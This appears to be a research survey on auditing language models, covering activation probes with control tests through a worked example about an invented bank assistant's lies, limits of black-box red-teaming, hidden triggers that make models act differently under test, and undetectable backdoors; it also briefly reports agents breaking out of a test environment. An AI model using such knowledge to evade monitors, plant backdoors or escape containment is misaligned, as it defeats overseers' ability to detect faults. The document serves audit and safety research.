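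Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted in a similar direction to DeepMind's. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey writes that the team historically aimed to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. It now puts more effort into work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring for misalignment that a model does not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason Lindsey gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so transcripts reveal less of the reasoning.

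## How an activation audit is run: extraction, control tests and reporting

Suppose a bank runs an open-weight model as a customer assistant. A red team finds that the assistant sometimes tells people an account has no monthly fee when it does. The red team can tell from the transcripts that these answers are wrong, but not whether the assistant had the right information when it gave them. The bank hires an auditor to find out from the model's activations. The bank and its figures are invented, but the studies cited are real.

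### Stating the question and the adverse result

Before extracting anything, the auditor writes down the question, the measure and the result that would count against the model. In their auditing experiments, Goyal and colleagues similarly choose a property to estimate, a measure of how good the estimates are, a probe that produces them, and labelled examples, some of which they hold back for the test. For the bank, the property is whether a wrong answer is a lie. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the assistant reliably gives the right answer when nothing in the prompt favours a wrong one.

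The auditor can often tell whether a wrong answer was dishonest or an honest mistake by asking again in neutral terms. For 300 of the wrong answers, asking again produces a mixture of right and wrong replies, which doesn't settle the question. The auditor plans to train a probe on the clear cases and apply it to these 300. The assistant fails if more than 30 of them score above a threshold that only 1% of honest answers exceed. If all 300 were honest mistakes, about three would score above it.

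The plan also has to define when the audit is inconclusive. A broken probe flags nothing, which looks like a clean result, so the auditor gives no verdict on the 300 answers unless the probe first passes its control tests. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) fixed their statistical tests before looking at the results and kept a record of every failed or abandoned run. An auditor can still explore freely with a sparse autoencoder or an activation explainer, as long as they then check any finding with a planned test on fresh data.

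### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

Activations depend on the model's weights, any adapter (a small set of extra weights added by fine-tuning), the numerical precision and the system prompt. If the bank's auditor downloads the public model and forgets to load the adapter, they will be auditing a different assistant from the one deployed.

Many services quantize their models, storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory. In *One Vector or Many?* (2026), a 4-bit format called NF4 changed averaged activations by 7 to 11%, and an 8-bit format changed them by 2 to 3%. Steering vectors fitted at full precision still worked on the quantized models. But a probe's threshold is more sensitive, because a small shift in every score can change the false positive rate considerably, so it is safest to extract activations at the precision customers get.

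If another company hosts the model, the auditor may not know what is running. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an earlier study in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the reference weights. Such a deviation doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. As *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, honest providers choose their own sampling settings, default system prompts and serving software, usually without documenting them. According to *CertClaim* (2026), several tests compare a service with the claimed model in only one configuration, so an honest change of deployment looks like substitution.

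Hashes are more reliable than comparisons of output. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing any part of the file almost certainly changes the hash. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a single hash covers the base weights and the adapter, and secure hardware then signs a statement that ties the model, the inputs and the system prompt to the output. In *Attestable Audits* (2025), the hardware also signs a record that links the hashes of the model and the audit to the audit's result, and later runs a model only if its hash matches. A provider can have a quantized copy audited and deploy the full model, with proof that the copy was made from the full model. An activation audit would then need an extra check, given how much NF4 quantization changes activations.

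The imaginary bank runs its own servers, so its auditor can hash the files there and copy the system prompt and the template that marks conversation turns. Rerunning a few logged requests and comparing the next-token probabilities should expose most remaining differences.

### Building labelled transcripts

Red-team transcripts are a good place to start because they contain the failures that matter. But if every lie comes from a red-team transcript and every honest answer from an ordinary customer conversation, a probe can score well by recognising red-team prompts rather than lies.

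The auditor therefore needs honest answers to the same sort of prompt. Many of the bank's false answers followed a system prompt that set sales targets, so the honest group includes the many true answers the assistant gave under that prompt. It also includes wrong answers on subjects where the assistant never gets the facts right. Without these, the probe might learn to detect false statements in general and flag every honest mistake as a lie. Whoever assigns the labels should work from the bank's documents without knowing the probe's scores.

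Pairs that differ in only one respect are better still. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probes trained on the originals wrongly flagged most of the harmless versions. When the researchers paraphrased these to remove the typical phrasing of an attack, most of the false alarms disappeared. Evidently the probes had relied heavily on the requests' phrasing.

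The auditor then divides the transcripts into four parts: one to train the probe, one to choose the layer and threshold, one for the final test, and one as a transfer set. Dividing them at random is a mistake because red-teamers reuse templates, so near-copies of the same prompt would end up in both the training and test sets. The bank's auditor keeps each template and each product within one part, and reserves mortgages and insurance for the transfer set, whose prompts come from different writers.

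### Choosing layers and token positions

Auditors often start with layers in or just beyond the middle of the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used layer 40 of an 80-layer Llama model for steering and activation explainers, and layer 50 for sparse autoencoders and the logit lens. No single layer suits every property, so the bank's auditor tries several on the transcripts set aside for choosing a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends analysing the trend across layers as well as the best score. A signal that rises and falls smoothly over twenty layers is easier to believe than one that spikes at a single layer.

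The token position where activations are extracted determines which explanations of a probe's signal are possible. At the last token of "there is no monthly fee", the activation contains information about those words, and a probe may be detecting only the answer's wording. The token that opens the assistant's turn comes before the answer, so a signal there cannot come from the answer's wording, although it can still come from the question's. But the model may not yet have computed anything about the lie at that point, so it makes sense to extract at both positions.

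### Extracting the activations

The usual software for running neural networks lets a programmer attach a hook to any layer. A hook is a function that receives the layer's output each time the layer runs. It can copy the output for reading, or add a vector to it for steering and pass the result to the next layer. The auditor extracts activations by attaching hooks to the chosen layers, running the model on each transcript and saving the vectors at the chosen tokens.

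The model doesn't have to generate the transcripts again. Attention at each token uses only that token and earlier ones, so running the model once over a finished transcript reproduces the activations from when it generated the text, apart from small rounding differences. An auditor can therefore investigate a month-old complaint, provided the model and the token sequence are the same. The sequence includes the system prompt, the markers between turns and any reasoning hidden from the user. Saved token IDs are better than saved text, which the software may split into different tokens the second time. If the bank has since updated its assistant, the replay produces the new model's activations on the old model's text.

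An auditor can use replay to read activations, but has to generate new replies to measure what a steered model would write, because steering changes the text as the model writes it.

Research libraries such as TransformerLens make hooks convenient but are slow on large models. Companies generally serve models with faster engines such as vLLM, which processes tokens from many requests together and spreads the model over several processors. The open-source add-on vLLM-Lens places hooks inside vLLM. The auditor specifies in each request which layers to read or which vector to add. For every batch, the add-on looks up which tokens belong to each request, so that a steering vector affects only the intended request. It moves the saved activations to ordinary memory and returns them with the reply. Processors that split the work within a layer all finish with the same residual stream, so the add-on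 saves only one copy.

With a tool such as vLLM-Lens, an auditor can apply a probe, an activation explainer and ordinary red-team prompts to the same running model, without switching between a fast program for generating text and a slow one for reading activations. vLLM-Lens covers only the residual stream, so an auditor who wants to examine individual neurons has to extend it or use a more flexible tool.

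### Control tests

| Control | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Text-only classifier on the same labels | The wording gives the labels away |
| Shuffled labels | The procedure produces good scores by itself |
| Control task | The probe can memorise arbitrary labels |
| Same network with random weights | The signal owes nothing to what the model learned |
| Splits by topic or source | The probe recognises a topic, template or writer |
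| Transfer set | The probe works only on data like its training data |
| Clean reference model | The detector also raises the alarm when there is no fault |
| Planted-fault model | The detector misses a fault that is there |
| Random steering vectors | Any disturbance would have the same effect |
| Correction for many tests | One of many layers or features did well by luck |

**Text-only classifiers.** *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes text-only baselines that take little compute. Three were logistic regressions, like the probe, and used the same training and test splits, but took weighted counts of words or character sequences as input instead of activations. The first used single words, the second added pairs of adjacent words, and the third used sequences of three to five characters. A fourth baseline used only the length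 of the prompt. The probe had to beat the character baseline, which did best, because a comparison with the weakest baseline would have overstated the probe's advantage.

How probes compare with text classifiers varies by property. Wang and colleagues found that word-count classifiers usually got more than 95% of harmful and harmless prompts right on data where probes got more than 98%. The probe in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) clearly outperformed a classifier built on word statistics. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for identifying the operations in a model's written reasoning beat the text baseline overall. However, the text baseline did slightly better on one measure for the step in which the model breaks a problem into parts, because models introduce that step with stock phrases. Auditors should therefore run the comparison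 separately for each label.

Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, provide a more convincing case for activations. They paired code containing a security flaw with the same code after the repair, and kept each software project within one part of the data so the probe couldn't benefit from knowing a project's style. On pairs matched for length, the probe ranked the flawed version higher 78% of the time, compared with 64% for word statistics and 50% for length alone. However, its signal followed the code that repairs add, which is real information but narrower than a general understanding of what makes code unsafe.

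Outperforming a word-count baseline shows little if the alternative to a probe is a language model that reads the transcript. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a suitable measure, the "black-to-white boost", which is how much better a monitor performs when it also receives the probe's scores. If the boost is zero, reading activations added nothing useful in that test, however accurate the probe was.

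**Shuffled labels and control tasks.** In the shuffled-label control, the auditor reassigns the labels at random and repeats the whole procedure many times. The average test score should be close to 0.50. An average of 0.60 would point to a mistake, such as picking the best layer by its test score. An average of 0.50 does not rule out that the original score came from topic or wording, because shuffling also breaks any link between those and the labels.

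Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned with probes that have enough capacity to memorise their task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word appeared. "Cat" might always be number 17. Nothing in ELMo's training could have taught it these tags, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its number. Hewitt and Liang define

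$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with an additional hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so it could have achieved its real-task score mostly by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 points and barely reduced its accuracy.

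Selectivity can also change the choice of layer. With the linear probe, ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer was more selective, at 31.4 points. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer's advantage may come from making each word's identity easier to read.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same tag. The best solution is therefore pure memorisation, and the task hardly resembles language. The objection is fair. Selectivity helps in choosing between probes, but it doesn't measure how much information a model's activations contain.

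An audit's control labels should follow any shortcut the probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict whether an activation from a chain of reasoning would succeed when patched in. Activations from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gave all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same position. Measured with AUROC instead of accuracy, selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes and averaged 0.26 to 0.28 in the two models tested. The bank's auditor could similarly shuffle labels only among answers about the same product.

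**Random networks and repeated tests.** In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain that predicted the emotions shown, because the researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of places tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, after replacing its weights with random numbers. A simple probe on the activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted sentiment better than chance. Random layers scramble the input but preserve some of its information, which a probe can use. If the bank's probe did as well on a random copy of the assistant, the bank could not use the score to infer anything about what the assistant had learned.

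Correction for repeated tests is mostly arithmetic. An auditor who tests 80 layers at the 5% level should expect four to pass when there is nothing to find, and 5,000 from a dictionary of 100,000 features. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. It is needlessly strict for layers, since neighbouring layers contain much the same information. An alternative is to repeat the entire search on every shuffled copy of the labels and keep the best score each time. With B shuffles, of which k match or beat the real result, the p-value is

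$$p = \frac{1+k}{B+1}$$

The lowest p-value that twenty shuffles can give is just under 0.05. Luo and colleagues began with 100 random vectors for each of three comparisons, so the smallest p-value they could have obtained after correction was 3/101, or about 3%. They wanted significance at 1%, so they increased the number of vectors to 320.

**Clean and planted-fault models.** When a detector finds no lies, the result is reassuring only if the detector can catch lies when they occur. To check this, the bank's auditor can train a copy of the assistant to lie about fees and run the same analysis on it. The auditor can also run the detector on a clean model, such as the assistant before its last round of fine-tuning, to measure how often it raises a false alarm. Sheshadri and colleagues measured how often the untouched Llama model displayed each of their 14 planted behaviours, then confirmed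 that the trained versions displayed it more often. They also set aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools, so that they could tune settings without running the full set of audits each time. An auditor who tunes a detector on one planted fault should test it on a different one.

Auditors still need to interpret differences between a clean and a suspect model carefully. Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the direction that represents a feature, which may make an existing feature look new in a sparse dictionary. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes another difficulty, the elicitation confounder. A tool that works on activations may succeed only because it gets the model to reveal more, in which case better prompts might have worked equally well.

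### What the bank's auditor may conclude

Suppose the control tests produce these invented AUROCs:

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe on the held-back transcripts | 0.95 |
| Best text-only classifier on the same transcripts | 0.93 |
| Probe trained on shuffled labels, averaged over many shuffles | 0.50 |
| Probe on new topics | 0.71 |

The 0.50 suggests that the procedure doesn't produce high scores from nothing. The 0.95 therefore reflects a real difference between the lies and the honest answers, but nearly all of that difference can be detected from the wording alone. For example, the assistant may use more reassuring phrases when it denies a fee. If the test set contains 100 answers of each kind, a score near 0.95 has a standard error of about 0.016, so the probe's lead of 0.02 may be due to chance. The probe may also have found a representation of lying, but these transcripts aren't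 enough to distinguish that from a difference in wording.

The probe's 0.71 on mortgages and insurance is better than guessing, but the auditor needs the text classifier's score on the same topics to interpret it. If the classifier scores 0.70, the probe has shown no clear advantage there either. If it scores 0.52, the activations contain something that carries over to new topics better than the wording does.

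Either way, the probe is too weak for this audit. If the scores of lies and honest answers both follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 1% of honest answers catches about half the lies at an AUROC of 0.95, but only about 6% at 0.71. If the disputed answers are as hard for the probe as the new topics, it would flag only about 18 of the 300 even if all of them were lies. The auditor had set the mark for failure at 30 flagged answers, so the assistant would have passed however many of its answers were lies.

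The auditor can report that both activations and wording separate lies from honest answers in the original transcripts, and that the probe retains a weak signal on new topics. The results don't justify telling the bank that the assistant knew the right answers, or that it didn't. The sensible next step is to collect pairs of lies and honest answers with closely matched wording and repeat the test.

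### Testing by intervention

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the model uses it, the auditor has to change the activations.

One option is to erase the probe's direction w from each activation h:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

The erased activation scores zero along w and is otherwise unchanged. If the assistant then denies fees less often, the direction probably contributed to the behaviour. If nothing changes, the model may still encode the same information along another direction, so this doesn't show that the information is irrelevant. Auditors can also use activation patching, which copies the part of the activation along w from a transcript with a lie into one without a lie, to see whether the answer moves towards the lie.

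The auditor can also steer along w and compare the effect with that of steering along random vectors. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) used five random vectors, each with the same norm as the real vector, and kept them fixed across all prompts and answer formats. The main results changed little from one random vector to another.

Luo and colleagues found that vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees, which complicates this comparison with random vectors. They therefore adjusted each vector's strength until all had about the same effect on next-token probabilities for unrelated prompts. They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, side with the facts against a mistaken user. Random directions had on average 26.5% of its effect. Directions only loosely similar to it, with a cosine of about 0.3 (1 means the same direction and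 0 a right angle), had 73%. A larger effect than random vectors have shows that direction matters, but many other directions might have worked nearly as well.

A control that looks stricter can fail because its vectors still contain much of the concept being tested. Luo and colleagues also built vectors from the original prompt pairs after swapping the two sides of randomly chosen pairs, which ought to cancel out the concept. A quarter of these vectors still had a cosine above 0.5 with the real one. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, and all four pointed in nearly the same direction as it. Luo and colleagues recommend publishing these cosines, which can be computed without running the model again.

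Their mirror test is probably the most useful one for an auditor. They presented each fact to two models twice, once with a user who had it wrong and once with a user who had it right, and scored the answers in two ways. When the user was wrong, steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method. When the user was right, it lowered the score in three of them. This suggests that the vector made the model more likely to contradict the user, not more truthful. The bank could similarly check that removing the "lie" direction doesn't make the assistant invent fees for free accounts.

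Auditors also need to check how steered replies are scored. Luo and colleagues compared an automatic judge with three human raters and found agreement of 0.56, where 1 is perfect. The team had required 0.80, so it did not base any confirmatory result on the judge's scores.

### Reporting the audit

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard format for the context readers need to judge an audit. Throughout the card, auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. Its six headings are adapted here to activation audits.

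| Heading | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Who the auditors are | Relevant expertise and background |
| What they evaluated | Hash of the weights and adapter, precision, system prompt, the question, anything excluded, and changes that would make the audit obsolete |
| How they evaluated it | Source of the labels, splits, layers, token positions, pooling, number of layers and features tried, every control score |
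| Access and resources | Outputs only or activations and weights, safeguards on or off, time, staff and computing power |
| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, conflicts of interest, confidentiality agreements |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, what someone redacted, where to send corrections |

Existing reports disclose the least about access and integrity. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on leading models from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86 overall, 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for integrity. The scores measure disclosure rather than the quality of the work, so a report that admits it had no outside review and explains why gets full marks for that item.

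The conditions of an audit can change how much its findings mean. After OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A reader who knows about these limits will give less weight to the absence of a finding.

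An activation audit should also make clear what kind of claim it supports. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to state whether a finding is descriptive, predictive or causal, how uncertain it is and which other explanations remain open. Models can be made to defeat activation readers, so a clean result from any activation audit does not prove that a fault is absent.

The imaginary bank's report would list the 300 disputed answers as unresolved and include all four scores. It would also state that the findings no longer apply if the bank changes the adapter, the precision or the system prompt.

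## Theory: what testing by prompts can and cannot establish

A model can still have a fault even if red-teaming or an activation audit finds none. How much a clean red-team result shows depends on how the testers chose their prompts and how closely the tests resemble real use.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Suppose one request in a million triggers a fault. If ε is the failure rate, the chance that m random tests include at least one failure is

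$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

For 10,000 tests this comes to about 1%. If the service then handles 100 million similar requests, the fault will appear about 100 times.

If m tests produce no failures, a tester can find an upper bound on the failure rate ε by setting (1−ε)^m to 0.05. The bound is about 3/m, a result statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were higher, the tests would have had more than a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. So 10,000 clean tests are compatible with a rate of 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 failures in 100 million requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests.

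These figures hold only if the tests are a random sample of real requests and the judge recognises every failure. They also require each prompt to be either always safe or always unsafe, but models choose their words partly at random. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models, 10,000 times each. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token, but with 74.0% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Errors by the judge model may account for some of the increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag 63% of the requests at least once even if the model never complied. But only 17.9% of the requests were flagged at least once for Olmo-3-7B, so the judge must make fewer mistakes than that, at least on that model's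 replies.

Prompt tests can also help forecast failures that have not yet been observed. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test prompt would produce a harmful answer, even if it had not yet done so. The highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of prompts increases, so the researchers fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Most of the experiments used token probabilities, which require grey-box access, and the method assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

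### What a directed search changes

Red teamers do not choose prompts at random. Suppose the one-in-a-million fault occurs only in questions about doses of veterinary drugs, which make up one request in 10,000. The failure rate within that topic is 1%, so 300 prompts about veterinary doses have a 95% chance of exposing the fault. But a red team that never thinks of veterinary drugs will miss it, however many prompts the team writes. The rule of three then puts an upper bound on the failure rate only for the kinds of prompt the team tried.

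Three failures in 300 such prompts don't mean that 1% of users will encounter the fault. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a tester has to correct for how much more common each prompt was in the search:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[\text{failure}] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

Here p is the distribution of real prompts, q is the distribution the search used, and F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. In the example, p/q is 1/10,000, and multiplying the 1% by this ratio gives back one in a million. This technique is called importance sampling. Human red teamers can rarely calculate p/q, so their attack success rate does not estimate the risk to users.

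In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the technique on transformers with one, two and four layers. They picked tokens that the models output for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and gave each method 65,536 runs to estimate the rate. Some methods used gradients to search for inputs and then applied the correction. Another split each final activation into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which made 4.3 billion artificial activations from 65,536 real ones. Both approaches beat random sampling, and searching for inputs generally worked better. However, an input search can only count failures it can find, and Wu and Hilton remain interested in activations because they want estimates for cases where the search is too hard.

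Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that the input search often finds no examples of the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. Recombining activations avoids this, but tends to overestimate because the two parts are not really independent. Their own method moves through the space of activations in stages, much as one could reach a one-in-a-billion event through nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. It was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal in the two-layer one. When the scoring punished underestimates heavily, recombining activations could do better because it errs on the high side. These results cover only single tokens in tiny models, and estimating how often a commercial assistant gives dangerous advice is a very different task.

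Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models. They steered a model's activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the steered model, and corrected for the difference in probability between the steered and original models. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly querying the original model, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability that a request would produce a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to its paraphrases.

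### When deployment differs from testing

So far the tests and real use have followed the same distribution, or differed in a known way. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers what happens when they differ in a way the tester can't see. In this model, a hidden variable z is 1 for "trigger" inputs and 0 for all others. An unsafe model behaves exactly like a safe one unless z = 1. Triggers make up at most a share ε of test inputs and at least a share δ of deployment inputs, with δ larger than ε. The variable might stand for snow, in the case of a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather, or for a language model's recognition that it is being tested. If the average harm is ℓ₁ on triggers and ℓ₀ elsewhere, and p is the share of triggers in deployment, the risk to be estimated is

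$$R = p\,\ell_1 + (1-p)\,\ell_0$$

Srivastava's first theorem is about a tester who draws m random test inputs and sees only outputs. With L for the difference between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀, the expected error of any estimate, for either the safe or the unsafe model, is at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

Suppose one in a million test prompts is a trigger, but one in ten deployment prompts is, and triggers always cause harm in the unsafe model. The true risk is 0 for the safe model and 10% for the unsafe one. In 10,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that no trigger appears and the two models give identical answers. An estimate based on those answers can't be close to the true risk for both models, and by the theorem the unavoidable error is about 2.5 percentage points.

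The second theorem allows the tester to choose each prompt in light of earlier answers, as a red team does. Srivastava scatters the triggers over all possible inputs with a random hash function, so that every new prompt has the same chance ε of being one, whatever the strategy. The error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

This is a much weaker limit because it depends on ε instead of δ. In the same example, it guarantees an error of only about one in four million. Triggers scattered this way are on average as rare in deployment as in testing, so they pose little risk. Real faults also tend to cluster around topics or styles of request, which gives red teamers something to look for.

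A third theorem uses cryptography to restore the large gap. It relies on a trapdoor one-way function f, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret. An input consists of two strings, x and π, and is a trigger if f(π) = x. Random test inputs practically never satisfy this condition, but someone with the secret can compute a matching π for any x and so make every deployment input a trigger. No tester who sees only outputs and has a realistic amount of computing power can distinguish the safe model from the unsafe one. The theorem requires that the tester cannot compute f, since otherwise they could pick any π and calculate the matching x. Even without cryptography, a long random password would be just as hard to discover from outputs, though a defender who once saw it in a log could block it.

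The last theorem gives the auditor a probe for z. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggers it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus one, so a probe that is right 90% of the time on both has γ = 0.8. According to the theorem, the auditor can estimate R to within an error r, except with probability η, from

$$m \ge \frac{18}{\gamma^2 r^2}\,\ln\frac{12}{\eta}$$

samples from deployment and the same number from testing. With r and η both at 0.05, that is about 62,000 of each. The number does not depend on how rare triggers are in testing, and Srivastava concludes that access to internals bypasses the barrier.

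The theorem does not support that conclusion, because it assumes the auditor also has samples from deployment, which the black-box testers never had. With those samples, a black-box auditor could score the outputs and take the average. By the same statistical inequality that Srivastava uses, about 740 samples would achieve the same accuracy. The proof also mistakenly ignores how common triggers are among the test samples when it corrects for the probe's errors. If triggers are very rare, the 90% probe's estimate of the harm on triggers is close to the harm on ordinary inputs.

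One step of the argument does hold. An auditor who knows a probe's error rates can estimate how often the hidden variable is 1 in real traffic. If the 90%-accurate probe flags 14% of requests, the true share is (0.14 − 0.10)/0.8, or 5%. This estimate could be useful when the outputs look harmless, but measuring the error rates requires known examples of triggers. Srivastava stresses that the theorems concern worst cases and do not show that ordinary models have such a hidden variable.

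### The argument that black-box access is insufficient

Casper and colleagues argue that auditing an AI system's inputs and outputs is no substitute for white-box access, meaning direct access to its internals. An auditor can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, so the result depends on guesses about which ones matter. A developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. The auditor also can't rely on models' explanations of their own decisions, which are often unfaithful. With white-box access, an auditor can use every black-box method as well as others, such as fine-tuning, which can bring out dormant abilities. Google took the opposite position when it lobbied the European Union over a draft of the AI Act in 2021, arguing that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to source code, such as auditing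 inputs and outputs.

No finite set of queries can guarantee how a model behaves on other inputs without further assumptions. Auditors who read activations also test a finite set of inputs, so they face the same problem unless they can prove something from the weights. An auditor with more access can still run every prompt-based test, but the audit won't necessarily be better when time is short, because interpretability work leaves less time for testing prompts. Random tests can put an upper bound on how common a failure is, so Casper and colleagues go too far when they write that black-box methods can only show that failures exist.

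Some of the claimed advantages of white-box auditing depend more on the developer's permission than on access to internals. One objection to black-box auditing is that the auditor cannot study a model separately from its input and output filters, but the developer could switch the filters off without revealing any weights. Auditors can also fine-tune a model without seeing its weights, and OpenAI has already offered fine-tuning through an API.

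Their main example of what internals can show is sycophancy, where a model panders to the user's views. They argue that if no classifier could tell from a model's activations whether the user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against political sycophancy than any set of sample answers. The reasoning is sound if the information is absent, because the output can't depend on something the model doesn't represent. But the user's statement is part of the model's input, so some activations will almost certainly encode it, and the auditor would then learn only that sycophancy is possible. Even if one classifier failed to detect the information, another might succeed.

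The claim that white-box attacks are stronger is empirical. It is well supported for image models, where an attacker can adjust pixel values smoothly by following gradients. For language models, Casper and colleagues concede that some black-box methods are competitive and that people write some of the most effective attacks. They argue instead that gradient methods find different failures, such as strings of gibberish that no person would think of. The success of OpenAI's GPT-Red, which had no access to its targets' gradients, has since weakened the case for gradient methods, though it doesn't show which additional failures a gradient search would have found.

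Some researchers also recommend attacking activations directly, since a change there can represent a whole concept. Research on image models suggests that resistance to such attacks predicts resistance to attacks through inputs. A successful attack on activations is harder to interpret, because it may have put the model into a state that no prompt could produce.

Casper and colleagues are most hopeful about understanding a model's mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour on broad classes of input, and cite sparse autoencoders as recent progress. The disappointing comparisons from 2025 have made that route look less promising. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives some support to the general idea. It calculates how each layer's weights transform the distribution of inputs. For wide networks with random weights, this predicted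 average outputs more efficiently than running the network on samples. The paper conjectures that such analysis can match any other method of estimation if the analyst also knows how training produced the weights, but this has not been established for trained language models.

### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Even with full access to the weights, an auditor may be unable to find a backdoor. For example, a company hired to train a bank's loan classifier could add a backdoor that lets it get any customer approved by changing a few digits of the application. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a backdoor can be practically impossible to detect.

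"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes a way to hide a backdoor from black-box testing using digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier changes its answer if the input contains a valid signature. Without the key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original classifier. This works for any classifier, given standard cryptographic assumptions, but the guarantee doesn't extend to an auditor who can read the weights.

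"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves a narrower result for white-box audits. In random Fourier features, the classifier relies on random numbers that the developer draws before training. A dishonest developer can draw them with a secret pattern and then train honestly. If a certain problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient algorithm can distinguish this classifier from a clean one, even with the weights and training data. The paper proves something similar for networks with one hidden layer. These proofs also apply to activation audits, since the weights and the input determine every activation.

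According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), the lattice-based backdoor of 2022 is undetectable but gives its owner little advantage, because anyone can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong without the key. They extend the idea to deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, whose later layers neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers. The developer of such a network can know a secret change to the input that leaves the output almost the same, whatever the input is. Finding any comparable pair of inputs without the secret is infeasible under lattice assumptions. The backdoored and clean networks are so similar statistically that they could barely be told apart even with unlimited computing power.

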